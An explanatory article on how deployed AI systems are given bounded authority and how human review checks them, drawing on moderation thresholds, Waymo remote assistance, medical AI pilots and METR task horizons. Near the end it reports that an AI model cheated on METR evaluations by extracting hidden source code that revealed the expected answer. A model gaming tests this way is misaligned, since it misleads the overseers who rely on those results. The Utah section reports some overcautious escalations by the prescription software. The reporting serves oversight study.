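# How deployed AI systems are limited in what they may decide, and how human review enforces the limits

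## What bounded authority and human review mean

AI systems in daily use decide whether a post stays online, whether a car brakes, and whether a software agent deletes a file. The organisation that runs such a system can give it bounded *decision authority*, the set of things it may do without a person agreeing first, and use *human review* for the rest. In human review, a person checks the system's decision and can change it, either before it takes effect, while the system runs, or afterwards.

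That last condition excludes some arrangements that look like oversight. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors privacy in EU institutions.

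### One reported post

Suppose a Facebook user reports a post as hate speech. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one AI model predicts whether the post is hate speech. A separate system, the "enforcement technology", then determines whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human review team. Because the systems are separate, Meta can change what happens to a post without changing the model that assessed it.

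The model's prediction is a number. It might give this post a violation score of 0.97, which means an estimated 97% probability that the post breaks the hate speech rule. A *confidence score* is a number that a system attaches to its output to express how likely the output is to be right. A post with a violation score of 0.03 is also a confident case, because the model is in effect 97% sure that the post is fine. The model is least sure about posts with scores near the middle of the range.

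A *threshold* is a score at which the handling changes. Suppose a gate has two thresholds (the numbers are invented). It removes every post scoring 0.95 or above, leaves up every post scoring below 0.30, and sends the rest to a person. It would remove our post but send a post scoring 0.60 to a reviewer. Passing a case from machine to person is called *escalation*. If 1,000 reported posts arrive, and 100 score at or above the upper threshold, 750 below the lower one and 150 in between, the machine decides 850 alone. Its *coverage*, the share of cases it decides without a person, is 85%.

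Machine learning researchers have studied this set-up since about 1970 as the "reject option". *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a model m that takes an input x and returns either its prediction h(x) or the symbol ∅, meaning that it declines to predict. In a common version, set out in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), the model finds the label with the highest estimated probability and declines if that probability is below a threshold t. Raising t means more rejected cases and, if the probability estimates are reasonably accurate, fewer errors among the rest. Coverage is one minus the reject rate. With two labels and t at 0.95, the machine would decide a post itself if the estimated probability of a violation were above 0.95 or below 0.05. A moderation gate need not use such symmetrical thresholds, since a wrongful removal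 (taking down permitted content) and a missed violation (leaving up forbidden content) may not be equally harmful, and the right place for each threshold depends on the harm from each error.

Operators change their thresholds. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). In the invented example, suppose the upper threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.99 and 60 of the 100 posts no longer reach it. Someone must then choose whether those 60 go to reviewers or stay up without review. If they go to reviewers, coverage drops to 79% and the reviewers have 40% more work. If they stay up, coverage doesn't change, and the platform accepts more missed violations in return for fewer wrongful removals.

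In practice, a user's report does not guarantee that a person will look at the post. When Meta's technology can analyse the post, Meta lets it act, or not act, on the report automatically. Posts with unclear sentiment, complex language or imagery that depends on context go to people, who review them in an order set by severity, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Some reports have ended with no review by a person. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) reproduced a message in which Facebook told users that it could not review their report because of high volume. The post then stays up by default, so in a count of outcomes it looks the same as a post that was judged acceptable.

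People also can't rely on a system to escalate cases unless someone has built a mechanism for it. One of the flawed assumptions the EDPS lists is that automated systems will hand unusual cases to people. Without that mechanism, a system may register high uncertainty and proceed anyway.

### Calibration

The gate's reliability depends on the confidence scores it uses. *Calibration* is how closely those scores match the actual share of correct outputs. If about 80 of 100 outputs scored at 0.8 are correct, the system is well calibrated at that score. If only 60 are correct, it is overconfident, and if 95 are correct, it is underconfident.

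An overconfident model removes more posts wrongly than its operator expects. An operator who sets the removal threshold at 0.95 expects at most 5 wrongful removals in every 100 posts the model takes down. If only 85 in 100 posts with such scores actually break the rules, there will be 15. The gate can't detect this because it uses only the score, so somebody has to check a sample of the removals by hand. More generally, Hendrickx and colleagues note that when a reject option uses a confidence measure taken from the predictor, the quality of its decisions to abstain depends heavily on the quality of that measure.

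A well-calibrated model can still be useless. Suppose one in ten reported posts breaks the rules, and a model gives every post a score of 0.1. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't separate the posts that break the rules from the rest, because every post falls on the same side of any threshold.

Calibration is also an average, so it can hide differences between groups. Suppose that 50 of the earlier 100 outputs at 0.8 concern posts in one language and 50 concern posts in another, and that the model is right on 45 of the first 50 and 35 of the second. It is right on 80 in total, so it looks well calibrated. But speakers of one language face a 10% error rate and speakers of the other face 30%, at the same score and under the same threshold.

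### Hard cases and unfamiliar cases

A model may err because the case is hard, which Hendrickx and colleagues call *ambiguity*, or because the case is unlike its training data, which they call *novelty*.

Ambiguity arises when the model cannot recover the right answer even though it may have plenty of similar examples. Sometimes the inputs do not contain enough information. Two posts may contain the same words, one as a threat and the other as a joke between friends, and a model that receives only the words cannot tell them apart. Sometimes the model is too simple, as when a straight line has to divide two groups whose true border is a curve. More training data of the same sort fixes neither problem. Novelty arises when the input is too different from anything in the training data. This can happen because no training set covers every situation, sensors break, conditions change over time,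 and some people construct inputs to mislead the classifier.

A case can be hard to judge even when the material is familiar. Meta's account of its enforcement technology gives an example with three images. The first contains misinformation about public health. The second is a screenshot of the first, with the computer's menu bar along the top. The third looks almost identical, but two small changes of wording have made the headline accurate, so it should stay up. If the technology is too aggressive, it removes the accurate version along with the false one. If it is not aggressive enough, it lets the screenshot through. Meta adds that people find the comparison fairly easy, so whether a case is hard depends on who or what is judging it, and on what that judge can take in.

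The reverse would happen if drug sellers adopted a new code word. *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, a March 2026 page from Meta, lists evolving slang and coded language for drug sales among the things Meta's systems have to adapt to. Reviewers who know the word would all recognise the post as a plain advertisement, but the model has no example of the word in that sense. More labelled posts do help here, and a modest number may be enough.

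Many failures happen partly because a situation is unfamiliar to the system and partly because it is hard to perceive. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing a highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The EDPS attributes this to unusual lighting and to atypical obstacles that were rare in the training data. A truck across the road is easy to interpret, which suggests that unfamiliarity played a part, but a white truck is also hard to see against a bright sky.

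The distinction matters for the gate because the two kinds of risk can affect the score differently. An ambiguous post similar to the training data tends to get a middling score, which the gate escalates. An unfamiliar post might get any score. In a simple linear classifier, the score depends on which side of a dividing line the input falls and how far from the line it lies. An input far out on one side, where there was no training data, can therefore score 0.99 and skip human review. One remedy that Hendrickx and colleagues describe is a separate filter that compares each input with the training set before the predictor handles it. They note that designers typically use such a filter only for novelty; detecting ambiguity requires information from the predictor.

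### When a person looks

Escalation brings in a person before the system acts. An organisation can also involve people at other points, and the timing determines what they can still prevent.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two causal roles for a person overseeing a system. She may be a gate, meaning that the system cannot act until she agrees, or a switch, meaning that the system acts by default and she can stop or redirect it. Review before an action is a gate. On a content platform, it can prevent a wrongful removal altogether, but a violating post can still do harm while it waits for review unless the platform hides it in the meantime.

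For Baum and Laux, supervision during operation works only if a person can step in before the decision takes effect, however much time that allows. A batch of decisions held overnight for checking qualifies, but emergency braking in a car does not, because it is over before anyone could react. The EDPS regards oversight of the running system as the most consequential kind for much the same reason, since the output has not yet affected anyone.

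In checks done afterwards, a person reviews last week's decisions, or a sample of them, and looks for patterns. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, lists possible responses: retraining or recalibrating the model, redesigning its alerts, narrowing the conditions of use, or suspending it during an investigation. These responses protect people affected by later decisions, but they don't help those whose posts were removed last week unless someone also restores those posts.

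An appeal does reach back to the individual decision. The person affected asks for another look, and the reviewer can reverse the outcome. What the reviewer cannot return is the time. A post about a Saturday demonstration is not worth much when it reappears on Monday. Appeals also catch only the errors that somebody bothers to contest. (They fit awkwardly into Baum and Laux's scheme, where delayed correction aims at the system's future behaviour and not at a decision already made.)

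Baum and Laux add a form of control in which people set limits before the system runs and later revise them based on what it did, without watching it run. For example, people can adjust the distance at which an emergency stop triggers, even though nobody can veto the stop itself. Decision authority and the thresholds in a moderation gate are also limits of this type.

### Levels of automation

Engineers were grading the division of labour between people and machines long before content moderation existed. The standard reference is Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which builds on a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. Paraphrased from FAA's *Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), part of a design standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration, and numbered from the bottom, the levels run:

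1. The system offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out an action if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it determines that this is necessary.
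10. It acts entirely on its own.

The steps are not equal in size. Baum and Laux point out that the scale presents the move from level 5 to level 6 as one more increment, even though the person's role changes from approving actions to stopping them. If the reviewer is away, a level 5 system waits for approval, while a level 6 system proceeds.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects more broadly that a single scale implies that more automation always means less human control. He would rather treat the two as separate dimensions and aim for a lot of both. The braking example partly supports him, since the car brakes by itself while a person controls the settings. The ladder still works well enough for the narrower question of who has to agree before a given action happens.

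A single level cannot describe a whole system. Parasuraman and colleagues applied the levels separately to the different stages of a task, from gathering information to carrying out an action, and different actions can also have different levels. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks for confirmation before changing lanes (level 5), picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it (roughly 6 or 7), and brakes in an emergency without asking. Similarly, Meta automatically removes near-copies of known violating posts but leaves the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts to people.

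The level should vary because actions differ in how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. The FAA standard advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option (level 4). The EDPS (2026) checklist on human intervention likewise asks for more robust oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter approaches where it is low. The FAA's advice fits emergency braking poorly, because the risk is very high but a system that only suggested braking would be useless. The advice seems to depend on a person having time to act on the suggestion.

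A more capable system does not have to be given more autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do. Its own scale has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An agent that can use only a calculator might run all day without supervision, while one with access to many powerful tools might consult its user before every step.

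## Limits set by place, use and type of action

An organisation can set limits on a system before any case arrives. It can fix where the system may work, for what purpose, which actions it may take and how many, and whether someone must be able to undo them. For example, a car company can keep its self-driving cars off icy roads however confident the software is, and the owner of a software agent can let it read files but not delete them. Unlike a moderation gate, which sorts posts one at a time by confidence score, these limits don't depend on the score, so they still apply when an unfamiliar case scores 0.99. Their weakness is that somebody has to think of the relevant condition in advance.

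### The operating domain of a driverless car

A self-driving car's *operational design domain*, or operating domain for short, is the set of stated conditions in which it may drive itself. The term comes from J3016, a document in which the standards body SAE International defines the levels of driving automation. The 2018 edition, quoted in ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper*, describes the domain as the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These include weather and surroundings, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

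A car may leave its domain in the middle of a trip, for instance when it starts to snow, or have a serious system failure. J3016 calls the response to either event the *fallback*. A person or system continues driving, or the car reaches a "minimal risk condition" (SAE International, 2016), which in practice usually means a safe stop. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts cars into levels partly by who has to perform the fallback. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At level 4, which covers taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, the car must make the safe stop by itself.

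Under the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a developer therefore needs evidence that the car drives safely within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Without this evidence, the developer may have to narrow the conditions. A car with a good map can easily detect that it is about to cross the city boundary, but black ice is harder to detect because it looks much like a wet road.

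What counts as a safe stop is also not obvious. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) criticised the "minimal risk condition" in J3016 as ambiguous. A car stopped in a junction with its hazard lights on could block a fire engine, while a car parked at the kerb would be out of the way.

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, now has a very wide domain. Its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, describes the amended domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025. The domain includes all types of road, all speed limits, all hours of the day, and rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road, and anywhere outside a mapped area, which the amendment extended to San Diego and Sacramento, among other places. Waymo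 can also set tighter limits at certain times or around certain road features. If a car encounters conditions outside the limits in force, its software is supposed to be able to bring it to a minimal risk condition.

### How a Waymo car gets help

Inside its domain, a car still meets situations that its software can't resolve with confidence. For these Waymo employs remote assistance agents. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey in February 2026, Waymo described how a request works:

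1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and its software sends a request. It may do this even when it could proceed with confidence, as an extra check.
2. The request goes to an available agent with a certificate for that type of request.
3. While the agent looks at it, the software keeps control of the car and continues to work on the problem. In most cases it finds an answer before the agent does.
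4. Otherwise, the agent sends a piece of information or suggests a path. The average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds".
5. The software checks the suggestion against current conditions, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the suggested path.
6. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, which may come from any car.

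Waymo's agents can check whether a car is occupied or clean, confirm that it may cross a junction, and suggest a way around an obstacle. They watch a car only after it has sent a request, and they cannot steer or brake. As a partial exception, if a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move out of the lane at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Waymo wrote that nobody had yet used this tool outside training.

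Other companies set different limits. Tesla told Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the replies of seven companies. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, allows no remote driving. At May Mobility, an agent can approve a car going outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, so the limit there depends on the type of action as well as the place.

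Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for roughly 43 vehicles, though not all the vehicles are on the road at once. The fleet provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 per on-duty agent per hour. Around half of the agents work in the Philippines, and a team based in the United States handles collisions and other complicated events.

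These numbers show that the cars do most of their driving without help, but not how often they need it. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how frequently their remote staff intervene. Waymo called such figures trade secrets and added that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of performance because the software resolves most of them itself. The objection to the raw number is fair, but Waymo could have published the number of requests that agents answered.

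The title *Advice, not control* is accurate about steering but less accurate about permission to act. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the utilities commission that, at some junctions with dead traffic lights, a car that has requested confirmation waits until an agent responds. The agent is therefore a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, for that one action.

The software can reject bad advice, so it is meant to be a second check, but this failed in at least one case. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) argues that regulators should ask whether the car and its remote assistants are acceptably safe together. The school bus case supports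 this argument, because both the agent and the software contributed to the error.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are meant to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they mostly did. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars also requested confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that the human agents answering them fell behind.

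According to Waymo's filing, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual volume and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and sped up efforts to park the cars or return them to depots.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, the cars would still have crossed dark signals about 5,400 times without stopping that long. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it appears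 to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

The harm went beyond slow traffic. The same authority reports at least 63 manual retrievals, an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes, and cars in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. Designers treat stopping as the safe default, and it is usually easy to undo because the car can start again, but the delay to the ambulance could not be undone.

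This can happen quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten agents can each answer two requests from cars a minute, or 20 in total. If 15 requests arrive each minute, hardly any cars wait. If 30 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, the last of them for 15 minutes. A power cut puts all the cars in the same difficulty at once, whereas an operator that plans for average demand assumes that they get into difficulty at different times.

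A commentator at Stanford CIS noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the street might require freeing particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

Waymo's operating domain allowed its cars on the streets that evening. The conditions in its filing cover roads, speeds, weather, time and area, but not electricity or working signals. They also don't cover the number of people available to answer the cars' requests, which was the limit that mattered. Fortune (2025) reported that Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of autonomous vehicles, blamed operational management rather than the cars' software. This seems right, since the cars could drive through dark junctions but Waymo couldn't answer their requests fast enough.

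Companies can fix such a bottleneck by adding remote staff or running fewer cars. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available cars if necessary.

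Waymo mainly chose to reduce its cars' requests for confirmation. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and a sudden rise in requests about dead signals triggers an internal alert. A Waymo manager told a city hearing in March that cars that receive the blackout message "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo therefore responded to a shortage of reviewers by giving the cars more authority. It had introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days, and the 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can do without them. The evidence would be stronger if Waymo had also published how many crossings involved an agent and how often the agent told the car to wait.

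### Diagnosis without a clinician

No list of conditions can cover everything that happens on roads, but a medical test can have a much smaller domain. LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it onto the market as a system that gives a screening result without a clinician reading the image. LumineticsCore decides every case whose images it accepts, whereas some breast-screening systems use a score to decide which images radiologists must read.

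The evidence came from a trial by Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff without experience of eye imaging took the photographs after brief training, as they would in ordinary use. The researchers judged the software against a more thorough examination, in which an independent reading centre graded scans of the retina's layers and photographs showing more of the retina, taken by professional photographers.

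The researchers counted patients as diseased if they had more than mild retinopathy, the level at which a patient should see an eye specialist. They set targets in advance of at least 85% sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the test flags) and 82.5% specificity (the share of other patients it clears). Among the 819 patients they could fully analyse, the software reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

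The software also uses the reject option when photographs are too poor to assess. Staff can then retake them, dilating the pupils if necessary, and patients who still have no usable images go to a specialist. In the trial, the software produced a result for 96.1% of the patients whom the reading centre had been able to grade (its coverage), and the accuracy figures apply only to those patients. Quoting the 87.2% without mentioning the refusals therefore makes the test look slightly more complete than it is.

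At that sensitivity, the test misses about 13 of every 100 patients with the disease. Patients who test negative are told to come back in 12 months, so there is normally another chance to catch it. A false positive sends the patient to a specialist, who can correct the error. The FDA's restrictions follow the same reasoning. The agency advised against using the system during pregnancy, when the disease can progress very rapidly and a year is too long to wait, and in patients who already have symptoms such as persistent vision loss or who have had eye surgery. The system is also not authorized to detect other eye diseases, so a patient who tests negative may still have one.

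### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has tried to widen an AI system's authority in stages while patients are already using it. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. State and federal law technically don't let an AI program handle prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah officials waived the requirements and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot's stated aim, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, is to take repetitive work away from clinicians and make it easier for patients to stay on their medicines.

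*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot in which software may renew only 192 listed drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The pilot excludes pain medication, ADHD drugs and injectables, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, and drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring, according to Medical Economics (2026). The software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new one, change the treatment or handle controlled substances. A mistaken renewal therefore continues a treatment that a clinician once chose, and lasts at most 90 days.

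A patient first confirms that they are in Utah. The software then reviews their prescription history and asks clinical questions. It must pass the case to a physician if it finds worrying symptoms or a possible drug interaction. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system refused to renew its reporter's normally eligible prescription and transferred him to a doctor. He had refilled it recently, so the refusal may well have been correct.

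The system's authority to renew prescriptions widens in phases. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, physicians check prescriptions for the first 250 patients before the renewals go to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. A third phase follows, and pharmacists can escalate any renewal to a physician in all phases.

The accounts disagree about the size of the first batch. Becker's Hospital Review, Axios and *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, all describe 250 prescriptions in *each drug class*. The Dinsmore piece adds that physicians then sample about 10% of renewals. The difference is large because if 250 patients were spread evenly over 192 drugs, each drug would have little more than one patient, and the software could gain authority over a medicine that no physician had seen it renew. With 250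 in each class, physicians would have checked the software's renewals in every class.

Even 250 reviews can miss rare errors. If physicians found no errors in any of them, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2% (the usual 95% bound), and a dangerous mistake that occurs once in 1,000 renewals would have a 78% chance of not appearing. This is a reason to continue reviewing afterwards, as happens in the second phase.

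In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce about 655 renewal recommendations that physicians agreed with, 65 for which they wanted more information, 193 appropriate escalations and 87 overcautious ones.

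The 65 prescriptions matter most for the next phase, because the software would send them to the pharmacy before a physician saw them. They aren't necessarily errors, since a physician who asks for a blood test may still renew the prescription when the result arrives. The unnecessary escalations take time but do little harm, and the state has said it is in no hurry to reduce them.

The 91% warrants caution because the sample is small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out. The state has started an independent review. The physicians also worked from information the software had gathered, so they might not find out about a symptom it had failed to ask about. Better access to medical records could help, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026)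 considers whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's record from an in-person provider.

In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board, which had learned of the agreement only after the launch, asked for the pilot to stop. It argued that a renewal isn't clerical work, because somebody has to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. The state replied in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a licensed physician was approving every renewal in phase one. That answers the objection for the present phase but not for the later phases, which are the point of the pilot. The objection is strongest for patients whose condition has changed without their noticing, and weaker for those who would otherwise run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment.

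### What it takes to widen a limit

The retinopathy system had the strongest evidence before anyone relied on it. The researchers tested it in the setting where it would work, with the kind of staff who would use it, against targets set beforehand. To include pregnant patients or another disease, the company would need a new trial, because the FDA could learn very little about either from the first one.

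Doctronic began with less evidence. It told the state that its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Doctronic reviewed those cases itself, and they involved treating new complaints, whereas the pilot involves deciding whether, for example, a patient with depression should stay on the same drug for another 90 days. The pilot is meant to supply the missing evidence, which is reasonable while physicians approve everything. But as Becker's Hospital Review describes it, the next stage depends on the number of reviews, so a system could advance after 250 reviews even if it did badly in them. It would be safer to also require a minimum rate of agreement with physicians, set before the results come in.

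Waymo told Markey that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. This is good evidence about driving in general, but much weaker evidence about rare events that affect the whole fleet, because even a very long record may contain only a few of them.

How Waymo gains more authority also depends on which limit it wants to change. To add Sacramento, it needed the DMV to approve the new area, and then asked the utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. Waymo considers its technology "highly transferable" but still validates it in each new area before driving there without a human driver. It opposes having to submit a new 30-day attestation to the commission for such changes, arguing that an established operator already has the relevant experience. By contrast, Waymo changed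 how its cars handle dark traffic lights through a fleet-wide software update, and it told regulators that the power cut raised no safety issue for the commission's current rulemaking.

Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned about a similar problem in Utah. TechTarget reports that she fears "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny that the original version received. A regulator that reviews only the map and the drug list would miss such changes. To catch them, it would also need to know which decisions no longer require a person's agreement.

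## Does reliability fall as tasks get harder?

Organisations often extend a system's authority to longer and more complicated work. A software agent that has reliably fixed single bugs may next get a whole feature to build. How much checking it then needs depends on how its success rate changes as tasks get harder. The most developed evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

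### Time horizons

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as possible. They have about five years of relevant experience on average.
2. It averages the times of the successful attempts (using a geometric mean) to get the task's length. Where it has no reliable timings, it mostly uses expert estimates.
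3. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that it can use over many steps, attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% *time horizon*, and the length at which it crosses 80% is its 80% horizon.

A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent can run alone. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do.

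The fitted curve for the probability of success is P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^b), where t is the task's length, T50 is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. If b is 1, an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the method, reports a close match for the strongest model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

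Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and it has kept rising with later models. METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original set of 170 tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes on a new set of 228. Better models are more reliable at any given task length, but their reliability still falls as tasks get longer.

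METR focuses on the 50% horizon because it is the easiest to estimate. This measure is useful for tracking progress, but it is a poor guide to what an agent may do unsupervised, since few people would delegate work to a system that fails half the time. Even at the 80% horizon, an agent fails one attempt in five.

The estimates also become much less certain at the top of the range. METR warns that its 228 tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take the specific number literally. METR gives Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, only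 a lower bound of 16 hours.

Cheating also makes the estimated horizon less certain. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which attempts METR catches and how it scores them. A customer's problem won't come with a hidden answer, so someone who wants to know whether the agent can do similar work for a customer should count these attempts as failures.

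*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) is an update that addresses the shortage of long tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

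### A constant chance of failure

An agent that can do an eight-hour task might be expected to manage a 16-hour one, which looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple explanation of why it often fails. Suppose a long task is a series of steps, and failing at any one of them ruins the whole. If the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate decays like a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon is its half-life:

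S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a one-hour half-life succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

The model also implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, because setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = T50 × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 × T50. As a rough check, if three stretches of work each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so together they are about as long as the 50% horizon.

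Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Later models allow further tests. The figures below for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 are METR results that a forum user, tdo (2025), relayed in *tdko's Shortform*. The 80% horizon for Mythos Preview comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the commentator Ramez Naam.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | 80% horizon reported | Reported ratio |
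|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | about 4 h | at most 0.25 |

All four ratios are below 0.32. The models attempted largely the same tasks, so these aren't four independent tests, but the errors are all in the same direction.

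Claude Opus 4.5 seems to depart further from the prediction. If its failure rate were constant, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes (0.32 times its 50% horizon of 289 minutes). Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) describes its actual 80% result as only average. The best models a few months earlier had 80% horizons of 20 to 25 minutes, so an average result was probably far below 93 minutes.

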